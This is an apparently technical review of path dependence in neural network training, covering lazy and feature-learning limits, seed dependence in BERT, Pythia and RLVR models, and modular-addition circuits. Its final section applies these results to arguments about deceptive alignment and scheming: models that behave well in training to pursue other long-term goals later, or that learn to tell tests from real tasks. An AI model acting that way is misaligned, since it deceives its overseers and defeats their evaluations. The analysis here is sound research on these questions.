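The relevant comparison for laziness is between α = ½ and α = 1, where the loss differs by 0.040 in the best-shaped models and 0.087 in the deepest. The savings of 11.8 and 34.4 per cent do not measure the effect of laziness, because they are relative to µP with no depth factor. Dey and colleagues attribute µP's disadvantage to learning rates and other settings that suit shallow models but not deep ones.

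Even that difference has another possible cause, because settings from two-layer models carried over reliably to deeper models only with α = 1. Dey and colleagues suggest laziness is the reason, since the best settings for a shallow model depend on both linear and nonlinear effects, and with α = ½ the nonlinear effects fade with depth. They describe this explanation as a heuristic, and the direct check they report of the blocks' linearity used a toy model. Simon and colleagues consider it unclear which of the two depth limits is more important to study.

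### Fine-tuning can be nearly linear

For fine-tuning, the relevant linearization is around the pretrained weights. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that language models stay close to this linearization during fine-tuning.

Chizat and colleagues' condition for laziness gives a reason to expect fine-tuning to be close to linear when the adjustments are small. The relative change in the kernel is proportional to the initial error, and a pretrained model's outputs may already be close to the target outputs. Fine-tuning that requires a large change in behaviour may therefore be far from linear.

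Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, provide two such cases. They put the final weights of publicly released models into the linearization around the model that training started from, then measured how much the next-token probabilities differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The last column gives the share of weights that training left unchanged.

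| Trained model | Type of training | KL divergence | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised fine-tuning | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised fine-tuning | 17.946 | 69.5% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement learning, code | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.042 | 79.9% |
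| Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.052 | 79.3% |

If the divergences use natural logarithms, a value of 0.06 means that the trained model gives its own tokens about 6 per cent more probability, on geometric average, than the linearization does. At 12.73, it gives them about 340,000 times as much, so the linearization is useless for describing that model.

Both supervised models learned to produce extended reasoning, which is a much larger change than learning to label sentences. Two models are too few to show where nearly linear fine-tuning ends, but they show that not all fine-tuning is lazy. The table also shows that a sparse update is not necessarily lazy. Fine-tuning left more weights unchanged in Klear-Reasoner than in DeepScaleR or DeepCoder, yet Klear-Reasoner's linearization was by far the least accurate of the six.

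### Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards

The other four models in the table were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the successful answers more likely. Nguyen and colleagues set out to explain why RLVR often makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes, but helps little on problems they could not solve.

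Nguyen and colleagues first studied a small classifier of handwritten digits. They pretrained it on data in which some digits were much more common than others, then trained it further with rewards for correct answers. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits, and the fewer of its weights changed. From this result, they hypothesized that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) operates in the lazy regime, where the model relies on features from pretraining that suit only familiar problems.

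The measurements on language models support the first half of this hypothesis. The divergences in the table are small, and the main directions of hidden activity rotated much less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues also computed the tangent kernel of a 3-billion-parameter model on 256 examples and found that it changed only slightly. These released models therefore ended up close to their linearizations. But the test used weights found by ordinary training, so it does not show that linearized training would have led to the same model.

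The models also ended training at different distances from their starting points. Almost any model is nearly linear over a short enough distance, and the experiments did not compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at equal distances. The results may show only that typical RLVR runs stay close to their starting points.

The idea that laziness makes hard problems hard to learn is still a hypothesis. A simpler explanation is a lack of reward. GRPO, the algorithm used to train three of the four models, compares several answers to the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers are wrong. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time and writes eight answers, at least one will be correct only about 8 per cent of the time. Separating the two explanations would require varying how lazy training is while keeping the frequency of rewards fixed.

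Longer training can take a model out of the lazy regime. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model only on hard mathematics problems. After 512 steps, it solved 69.87 per cent of the problems in the OlympiadBench test set at least once in 128 tries, up from 68.77 per cent, whereas training on easy problems reduced the share to 66.38 per cent. When they extended training on the hard problems to 2,048 steps, the linearization began to break down. The model solved more of the problems it previously could not solve, but it could no longer solve some easier ones.

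### What a lazy later stage preserves

A lazy stage of training keeps the kernel it starts with. In a later stage, such as fine-tuning, that kernel contains features learned earlier instead of random ones. Suppose lazy fine-tuning on one example raises the model's output on it by 1. The output on a second input then rises by the kernel value between the two inputs divided by the first example's kernel value with itself. Two pretrained models that give identical answers before fine-tuning can have different ratios, such as 0.8 and 0.1, in which case the second output rises by 0.8 in one model and 0.1 in the other.

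Lazy fine-tuning can change a model's outputs but not which inputs the model treats as similar, so the final model depends more on pretraining. Anguita and colleagues found this greater dependence in diagonal networks.

RLVR remains history-dependent even when training is nearly linear, because the model generates the answers it learns from. If an early update makes one method of solving a problem more common, later updates will be based on more examples of that method, even if the kernel never changes.

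Features can also persist because gradient descent cannot change them. Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* for two situations that earlier training can create. A neuron can get stuck where its response is flat, as in Yang and Hu's counterexample, or a group of neurons can become exact copies, which get the same gradients and so remain copies. Adam did not separate the copies in their experiments, but in simple fully connected networks a single step with added noise of about 1 per cent of the gradient's size began to separate them.

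## Whether practical networks learn the same function from run to run

Researchers measure seed dependence in practical networks by training the same network with many random seeds and comparing the results. Average scores are usually close, but individual predictions differ more. On inputs unlike the training data, two runs with the same average score can behave in opposite ways.

### Average scores

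*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on language-model pretraining. It analyses fifty training runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run took 143,000 steps on the same 300-billion-token collection of English text. The seed set both the initial weights and the composition of the batches, so the study measures their combined effect, but it does not test history dependence.

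At each model size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, which had spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low scores. On four of the eight tests, no model did better than guessing, so the evidence of stability comes from the other four.

Judging by summary statistics of their weights, the two bad runs departed from the usual course early, but this was clear only in hindsight. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final scores from the statistics of an unfinished run. By this measure, the half-trained network lacked the predictive power that Hebbar and Hubinger associate with path dependence.

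Some of the variation in test scores is luck, because two runs that are equally accurate over all possible inputs may still get different numbers of questions right on a particular test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) separates this luck from real differences in accuracy. It fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The table gives standard deviations across runs in percentage points. The last column is what remains if the variances of the two sources add.

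| Model | Test score | True accuracy (estimated) | Luck of the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.83 |

Chance contributes about the same amount of variation between runs in both models, but real differences between runs are ten times as large in the larger model. Larger networks are therefore not always more repeatable, at least in fine-tuning.

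Even chance differences in test scores are evidence of seed dependence, because runs that gave the same answers would have the same score on a fixed test. BERT-Base's runs were almost equally accurate, but their scores differed slightly, so they must have made different mistakes.

### Predictions on familiar inputs

Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on individual answers with Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. κ peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If each question has four options and the models choose each option equally often, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions.

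This is more agreement than equal accuracy requires. If two models each got an independent, random half of such questions right and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, their κ would be only 0.11. The runs still disagree on more than a third of the answers.

They also compared each model with its own earlier versions. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, a model's agreement with its final version was a κ of about 0.5, roughly the same as between finished models from different seeds. Agreement then rose until the end of training. Some rise was inevitable, because the final model agrees perfectly with itself, but different runs were converging on different sets of answers.

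Fehlauer and colleagues found the early convergence and later divergence by comparing five of these ten seeds at each size. The models converged until about step 256, while they learned how common each word is, then diverged until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. They then slowly converged again, starting at about the time that induction heads formed. Neel Nanda had cited these structures as evidence against path dependence. On rare tokens, the models' predictions ended further apart than before training, when all were close to uniform.

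The loss fell throughout, even as disagreement grew, because two models can both get closer to the truth while making different errors. Suppose the true probabilities of four tokens are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and two models both start with 0.25 for each. One learns (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1) and the other (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1). Each model's KL divergence from the truth has fallen from 0.45 to 0.13, while the divergence between the models has risen from 0 to 0.22.

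Image generators agree much more closely. Simon and colleagues describe experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2024) with diffusion models, which turn random noise into images by removing it in stages. Models with quite different architectures produced nearly identical images from the same noise. These networks could not have shared initial weights, so the result also counts against seed dependence. However, the training task constrains what the networks can learn unusually tightly, because the distribution of training images determines the best prediction for every noisy image and the added noise spreads the training inputs over the whole space. Language models, by contrast, encounter many contexts that have no close match in their training data.

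### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

In the classic demonstration of seed dependence, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a data set for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

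On new examples of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples. All 100 were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples and all were wrong on another 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test for detecting models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that one sentence follows from another if it uses the same words. This often works on ordinary examples, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives accuracy on the five kinds of example where this shortcut fails. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

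| What the example turns on | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

The seed could thus determine whether a model used word order at all, even though it made almost no difference to the ordinary score. But the runs were fairly consistent on five of the test's six main categories, and every model failed on passives, so some failures came from the training recipe rather than the seed.

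Word overlap and real entailment agree on most of BERT's training examples, like the two inputs of the two-weight model in the first section, so relying on one rather than the other makes little difference to the loss.

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many minima that attract the models equally. Later work supports the existence of separate minima. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues grouped the 100 models by whether one could move between their weights without the loss rising. This gave essentially the same two groups as dividing them by their score on the word-overlap examples, with the models that used syntax in one basin of the loss and those that used the shortcut in another.

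The barriers between runs also suggest that this fine-tuning was not lazy, although fine-tuning can be nearly linear in some cases. A linearized model trained on a convex loss has no separate basins, because the loss on a straight line between two solutions never exceeds the higher of their two losses. If all 100 runs had stayed where a single linearization was accurate, there could have been no barrier between them.

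All 100 models shared one pretraining run, so the experiment did not test how a different pretraining run would change the result. McCoy and colleagues expected the models to vary even more if pretraining were also repeated.

### Abilities that only some seeds acquire

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough networks to see how outcomes are distributed. Their main tests again measure seed dependence, using 80 to 250 seeds for each setting.

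In one experiment, 200 small transformers of each size learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit sums. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. Single-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers at any width, even though they were perfect on the trained lengths. With three or more layers, some seeds succeeded, and the share that did rose gradually with size.

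Performance averaged over seeds therefore improves smoothly with network size, but a researcher who trains one network per size may see a sudden jump. Zhao and colleagues propose that this explains some of the "emergent" abilities that seem to appear at a particular scale.

Another experiment trained networks to turn statements into questions. English does this by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "the dog that can swim does bark" becomes "does the dog that can swim bark?" A network might instead learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first. The question examples in the training data fitted both rules, and test sentences showed which rule each network had learned.

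With three layers, the 80 networks formed a single group that followed the correct rule about 70 per cent of the time. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. Each of the larger networks applied one rule consistently, but they differed more from one another than the smaller networks did. Changing the other training sentences to favour the correct rule changed the proportions but did not eliminate the wrong rule, even when all of those sentences favoured the correct one.

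Training many large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with pretrained Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, 80 times for each setting, and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups. One group could not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least as well as guessing. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all learned the format, as did the smaller ones when questions made up more than 20 per cent of the mixture.

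These splits remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the answers instead of scoring them as right or wrong, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the models formed a single group. This suggests that the right-or-wrong scoring did not create the splits. The loss on the training mixture, however, had one smooth peak across models, so someone monitoring only that loss would not have known that the models had learned different things.

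### Shared features and different algorithms

Networks might have similar hidden representations even where their outputs differ. Simon and colleagues review evidence that these representations are similar across networks with different seeds, widths and architectures, and that the similarity grows with size and performance. Huh and colleagues (2024) found similarity even between language models and vision models. One proposed reason is that the networks all reflect the same structure in the data. The extent of the convergence is less certain because, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, it depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

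Similar representations also do not imply the same function. Two networks can have identical hidden features but combine them differently in the output layer. The networks may then agree on the training data and disagree on other inputs, as with the two BERT features above.

Researchers have compared learned algorithms most closely on modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found what they took to be two different algorithms for adding a and b modulo p = 59. Both place the numbers around a circle. The "Clock" adds the angles of a and b. The "Pizza" averages their positions and finds which slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

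The algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c. If w is the angle between successive numbers, then

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

On a 12-hour clock face, a = 1 and b = 7 are opposite each other. Their midpoint is the centre of the circle, so the Pizza gives every answer a score of zero, while the Clock gives the correct answer, 8, a score of 1. Real networks compensate by combining several circles with different spacings, or frequencies. In one Pizza network, accuracy was 32.8 per cent with a single circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

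This is weaker evidence of path dependence than it may seem. The typical Clock network had ordinary attention and the typical Pizza network had constant attention. That is a difference in architecture, so it doesn't count as seed or history dependence. However, Zhong and colleagues also report that small changes to the initialization can matter, and that one network can contain both algorithms.

More recent work disputes that the algorithms differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that all these networks approximate one method, based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of circuits, studying all the neurons that share a frequency as a group. In both kinds of transformer,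 two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation in the first layer's inputs, and the points formed the same disc. This held even for trained networks downloaded from Zhong and colleagues.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests seeds more directly. It fixes the training data for p = 31 and varies only the initialization. Every network was clearly a Clock by the measure Zhong and colleagues used to separate the two algorithms. Yet the networks' scores for all possible answers had a correlation of only 0.446 between two seeds.

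Different choices of frequency could explain much of this gap. There are 15 possible frequencies when p = 31, and the scores they produce are uncorrelated. If each network used six of them, chosen at random and weighted equally, two networks would have an average correlation of 0.40. Networks trained from different seeds would then use the same algorithm with different sets of frequencies. Whether they count as the same depends on whether one compares their methods, their answers or their exact outputs.

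### Different routes to the same features

As the earlier two-phase examples showed, repeating a run with new seeds cannot reveal history dependence. Comparing networks that took different routes through training comes closer to testing for it.

*Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained on the same tasks in two ways, one in which the network grokked and one in which performance on training and test data improved together. A talk on the work, *Same features, different encodings*, covers three tasks: modular addition, recognizing handwritten digits, and classifying snapshots of the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that are ordered at low temperatures and disordered at high ones.

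In the paper, grokking and steady training led networks to learn the same features. On the Ising task, the networks learned to calculate the energy of the snapshot. But how efficiently they encoded these features differed by up to a factor of ten between the two routes. Steady training could produce networks that compressed to a twenty-fifth of their original size, five times as much compression as grokking allowed.

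An experimenter has to change something in the set-up to produce both routes on one task. If the change lasts until the end of training, the runs have different recipes, so these results do not establish history dependence in the strict sense. They do suggest that a large difference in route can affect how the weights store the features without changing the features themselves.

The course of training can depend on the random seed. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks from 40 seeds on each of several tasks and tracked summary statistics of the weights. In modular addition, the runs took several different courses, and some generalized thousands of epochs before others. All 40 runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 followed the same course, but they diverged when Hu and colleagues removed the network's batch normalization and residual connections,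 which make optimization more stable. Stabilizing training on modular addition made its runs more alike. Hu and colleagues measured the course and speed of training, not the final function, but the result supports Hubinger's suggestion that developers can partly choose how path dependent their training is.

### Noise or several stable outcomes

In the feature-learning limit, training runs that differ only in their initial weights learn the same function. Finite networks can depart from this in two distinguishable ways. Finite-width noise scatters the runs around one outcome, and the scatter shrinks as the network gets wider. If training has several stable outcomes, the runs form separate groups, which may not get closer together as width increases.

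A one-variable model shows how tiny random differences can have a large effect at any width. Let x measure which of two solutions a network is heading for, and suppose that

dx/dt = x − x³

Training moves x away from zero to 1 or −1, depending on the sign of its starting value. Suppose the starting value is b plus a random term with standard deviation 1/√m, where b is the advantage the data give to the solution at 1 and m is the width.

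| Width m | Share of seeds ending at −1, b = 0 | Share of seeds ending at −1, b = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 38% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 0.08% |

If the data favour neither solution, width does not affect how often different seeds lead to different solutions. Greater width only delays the split a little. A start of 0.01 takes 5.3 units of time to reach 0.9, and a start of 0.001 takes 7.6. At infinite width x would stay at zero, so the limit would describe a network unlike the result of any finite run. If the data favour one solution even slightly, a wide enough network nearly always reaches it.

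The disagreements among the pretrained language models could well be ordinary noise. Larger models converged again late in training, and the earlier comparisons across widths suggest that language models need thousands of neurons per layer before their predictions nearly agree. Some of the disagreement may also come from the batches, which differed between seeds and can affect the outcome even at infinite width.

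The BERT results are harder to attribute to ordinary noise because the models lie in separate basins. The question formation results are even harder to attribute to noise because the two groups appeared only in the deeper networks, but that comparison varied depth, and the theory's prediction is about width. The Qwen2.5 results look more like the table's last column because the minority outcome disappears as the model grows, though a larger model also has more capacity to learn both the news and the question format.

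Greater width does not always help. On a counting task with 250 seeds per size, Zhao and colleagues found a range of widths in which wider networks did worse on average because fewer runs succeeded. They seem to have used the same learning rate for every width, whereas µP would have adjusted it, so the decline may be due to the scaling rather than the task.

Modular addition comes closest to the case with no advantage. When p is prime, multiplying all the numbers by a constant turns one frequency into another, so no frequency has an advantage in the complete set of sums. A training set that omits some sums breaks this symmetry, but perhaps only slightly. Greater width could still remove the disagreement between runs in another way, by letting the network learn every frequency. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that one-layer networks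 without attention have been found to use all the frequencies, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Similarly, in Yarotsky and colleagues' model, the seed affects the final function only if there are fewer hidden units than components to learn.

A direct test would fix the order of the data, widen the networks under µP, and count how many seeds fall into each group. If the minority group's share shrinks towards zero, the limit is a good guide to what wide networks learn. If the share levels off above zero, the limit fails to capture how the seed still affects which group a wide network falls into.

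## What the limits support in arguments about the goals training selects

A model can behave perfectly throughout training and still have a goal its developers did not intend. When several goals lead to the same behaviour on the training data, the inductive biases of training determine which one the model gets. One argument about the result uses path dependence, in three steps:

1. If path dependence is low, one can predict the trained model from a prior over functions and the training data, without following the run.
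2. Wide networks approach limits in which path dependence is low.
3. One can therefore ask which goals are simplest, or most probable under the prior, and expect training to produce those.

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) contains the first and third steps. It supports low path dependence with experiments, so adding the second step would strengthen the argument if the limits had the properties that step requires.

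### Two analyses of deceptive alignment

Hubinger compares three kinds of model. An internally aligned model has the intended objective as its own goal. A corrigibly aligned model aims to find out what its developers want and do it. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal, and behaves well in training so it can pursue that goal later. He assumes that training is demanding enough for all three to understand the objective fully and perform perfectly, so their behaviour in training does not distinguish them.

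| Kind of model | If path dependence is high | If path dependence is low |
|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Its goal must become exactly right before it understands how it is being trained | It must encode the whole objective |
| Corrigibly aligned | It must learn exactly whose wishes count, in many steps with shrinking gains | It must encode a reference to the objective |
| Deceptively aligned | A rough early goal only has to become long-term, a short change with a large gain | It can have the simplest long-term goal there is, but needs extra reasoning to act well |

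With high path dependence, the order of learning matters. Early in training, a model picks up rough goals. For example, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Hubinger expects the model to learn about its own training before its goals become exactly right. Once a deceptive model performs perfectly, changing its goal would not improve its performance, so apart from the effects of regularization, gradient descent leaves it with whatever goal it happened to have by then.

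With low path dependence, Hubinger compares the finished models directly. Each needs a model of the world, a way of planning and a goal. The first two are about equally complex in all three kinds of model, so he compares how complex their goals are. A deceptive model's goal can stay short however complicated the training objective becomes. Deceptive models are slower, because they have to work out that good behaviour serves their goal. Hubinger gives this less weight because the smallest models that just fit their data tend to generalize badly, so developers would avoid a strong bias towards speed.

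He concludes that training favours deception in both cases, and he leans slightly towards low path dependence. A commenter objected that a deceptive model must already represent the full objective in its model of the world, because it has to act on that objective. An aligned model's goal could then be a short reference to that representation, no longer than the deceptive model's goal. The comparison therefore depends on how strongly the prior penalises reusing something the network has already learned.

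### Determinism does not guarantee a prior

The argument's first step needs more than low path dependence. Suppose training always ends at the highest-ranked function that fits the data, under some fixed ranking without ties. Then adding an example that this function already fits cannot change the result, because the example can only rule out other functions that fit the original data, and those all ranked lower.

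Lazy training from the zero function passes this test. In the earlier worked example, the prediction on the new input was 0.933, and adding that input to the training set with the label 0.933 would change nothing.

Sign descent, the simplified form of Adam introduced earlier, fails the test. The table shows a linear model with three weights that start at zero and move in very small steps.

| Training examples | Final weights, gradient descent | Final weights, sign descent |
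|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) with output 1 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (1/2, 0, 1/2) |
| The same, plus (2, 1, 0) with output 1 | (1/2, 0, 1/2) | (4/9, 1/9, 5/9) |

The weights in the first row already give the correct output on (2, 1, 0). Adding that example still changes the result of sign descent, because its error early in training moves the second weight, and later steps do not fully reverse the change. Nothing is random, so every run on the same data gives the same weights, but no fixed ranking of functions can reproduce both results.

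Feature-learning limits can fail for a similar reason. Early in training, the network can make errors on an example that the final function would have fitted anyway, and those errors change the features.

Reasoning about the order of learning can therefore be the right method even when separate runs produce similar models. When asked, Hubinger acknowledged that early training and other runs might both predict the final model, but he set that possibility aside for the talk.

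### What the lazy limit counts as simple

The lazy limit ranks functions explicitly by their norm under the kernel. For the one-hidden-layer ReLU network of the earlier sections, with inputs on a circle, one can calculate this ranking exactly. The kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so its eigenvectors are waves around the circle. The table gives the squared norm of waves with a mean square of 1.

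| Number of waves around the circle | Squared norm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 117 |
| 8 | 585 |
| 64 | about 40,400 |

The lazy limit therefore favours smooth functions. (Because this network has no bias terms, its lazy limit cannot learn odd frequencies above 1 at all.)

A prior over short programs would rank these functions differently. The standard example is Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method whose prior favors whatever short programs can generate. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly invoke it as a possible part of the explanation of deep learning. Writing 64 instead of 1 adds only six binary digits to a program, which lowers its prior weight by a factor of about 64, but the squared norm rises by a factor of 10,000. Conversely, a single wave whose height is a random number with a thousand digits needs a long program but can have a small norm.

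Hubinger's comparison of goals also has no counterpart in this ranking. The norm depends only on a function's outputs, so two models that always act alike have the same norm, whatever their goals. Sharing a model of the world or a way of planning does not lower the norm. The hidden neurons keep almost exactly their initial features, so training cannot build either one.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) argues that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little. This bias would count against a scheming model, which would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being tested.

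The lazy limit supports this argument. In the same ReLU network, outputting 1 and −1 on two inputs 5° apart takes about 113 times the squared norm of outputting 1 on both. For inputs 60° apart, the ratio is 2.8.

However, a network that learns features can change which inputs it treats as similar. If it learns to detect tests, its kernel may assign low similarity to a test and a real task that look almost alike, which makes it much easier for the network to treat them differently. A model capable of scheming would have learned many such features, so the fixed-kernel calculation is weak evidence about it.

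### One goal or a blend

Asking which goal training selects assumes that it selects one. The diagonal network from the section on early training shows when that assumption might hold. Its training example had input (1, 2) and output 2. Suppose the two input coordinates represent two goals that recommend the same action throughout training, with the second represented twice as strongly.

With lazy training, 20 per cent of the network's output comes from the first goal and 80 per cent from the second. With training from very small initial weights, which produces feature learning, almost all of the output comes from the second. If the goals later require opposite actions, the lazy network follows the second goal at 60 per cent of full strength (80 minus 20), while the feature-learning network follows it at almost full strength.

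So only the feature-learning network selects a single goal, and a brief earlier phase of training on the first coordinate could reverse that result. In this model, at least, the conditions under which training selects a single goal also make that goal depend on early training.

Reasoning from a prior may work best for nearly lazy fine-tuning, because the features it keeps from pretraining could include concepts of what users want or what evaluators reward. The smallest-norm rule then gives a definite prediction of how fine-tuning will combine these concepts. But the prediction is usually a blend, and the prior itself depends on history, because pretraining determines which combinations have the smallest norm.

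### Counting functions and counting weights

Belrose and Pope wrote mainly against a counting argument in Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*. The argument is that a very wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme, while a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

They reply that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks always overfit. They cite a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers. Almost every function that fits the 992 examples is wrong nearly everywhere else, yet the trained network generalized.

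The reasoning also implies that larger networks should generalize worse, because they can represent more functions. Belrose and Pope report that, under µP, wider networks usually generalize better and never worse. The infinite-width limit illustrates their point. An infinitely wide network can approximate practically any continuous function, but training under µP on a given sequence of examples always gives the same one, regardless of the number of alternatives.

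Defenders of the argument answered in the comments that one should count settings of the weights, because simpler functions correspond to more settings. This version does not predict overfitting. In effect, it gives each function a prior probability equal to the chance that random weights would compute it.

Whether counting weights under this prior predicts the trained network depends on the limit. Conditioned on the training data, the prior exactly matches the lazy limit if only the output layer trains, in which case the network learns no features. As Yang and Hu noted, the prior fails under µP, where every layer learns features, because every seed starts from the zero function.

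### Approximately Bayesian training

Noise and weight decay can make feature learning Bayesian again. Apart from a constant, the noisy one-hidden-layer network described earlier minimizes

training loss + T × D

where T is the strength of the noise, ρ is that of weight decay, and D is the relative entropy between the trained population of neurons and a Gaussian one with variance T/2ρ. A large D means that random draws from the Gaussian would be very unlikely to resemble the trained population. For a finite network of m neurons, the weights settle into an exact Bayesian posterior, with that Gaussian as the prior and the loss multiplied by m/T.

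This limit comes closest to supporting the argument because it combines feature learning, a single outcome and an explicit prior. Given enough time, training in this limit would also erase the accidental goal in Hubinger's high-path-dependence story. But the earlier caveats about waiting time and depth still apply, and the prior measures distance from random weights instead of the length of a goal.

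For practical networks, Hubinger relies on experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who compared the probability that gradient descent finds a particular model with the probability of getting the same model by drawing random initial weights and keeping only those that perform well. Hubinger describes the two probabilities as similar, with some differences, and infers that the details of gradient descent mostly do not matter.

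Even if training samples from a posterior, runs can still differ widely unless the posterior is concentrated on one function. If the posterior gives one way of generalizing a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent, two runs will disagree 48 per cent of the time. Hubinger cites the BERT models that generalized differently as evidence for high path dependence, but they could also be samples from a broad posterior.

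Exact Bayesian sampling would rule out history dependence, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the current data. Comparing ordinary runs with random draws does not test for history dependence, since none of the runs includes an intervention that was later withdrawn.

The match also has to be precise enough to show which goal training would select. Hubinger measures in bits how strongly training favours deception, and contrasts a gap of 10 bits with one of 10,000. A gap of 10 bits would make a deceptive model about 1,000 times as probable as the alternative. Two sets of probabilities can be closely correlated across many models and still differ by that factor for a particular model.

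He suggests that ensembling might overcome a gap of 10 bits. If runs were independent samples, about one in 1,000 would avoid deception, although developers would still need a way to recognize that one. If every seed gave the same function, as in a feature-learning limit, training 1,000 networks would not help.

### Consistency between developers

Some conclusions follow from determinism alone, without a prior or a definition of simplicity. If every seed gives the same function, a developer who examines a trained model can expect another developer who repeats the recipe to get the same function. Convergence across widths extends this to networks of different sizes, as long as they are wide enough.

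Developers use different training recipes, and small differences between recipes can matter even when seeds do not. Suppose that, in the one-variable model of the previous section, one developer's data give the first of two solutions an advantage of 0.01, and another's give the second the same advantage. At a width of 100,000, more than 99.9 per cent of each developer's runs would agree with one another, but the two developers would get opposite results. Hebbar and Hubinger list variation across runs and sensitivity to the set-up as separate properties, and the limits establish only that variation across runs can disappear.

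Determinism also does not let developers choose a prior. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* considers the possibility that solving alignment will require a specific prior, such as one that penalizes circuit size. High path dependence would make such a prior almost impossible to construct, because training might have no workable route to the solutions it favours. But the sign-descent example shows that a deterministic process may not follow any ranking of solutions. In the lazy limit, developers can choose a ranking through the kernel, but only one that a kernel can express.

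Reinforcement learning is a further difficulty, because a model's behaviour affects the data it trains on. When asked whether his analysis covered such cases, Hubinger said it did, if training includes everything before the model first has a chance to take a catastrophic action. This broad definition of training preserves his definition of deceptive alignment, but it does not extend the infinite-width results, which hold for a given sequence of training examples. Two runs that sample their own actions will generally train on different sequences, so even infinitely wide networks could learn different functions.
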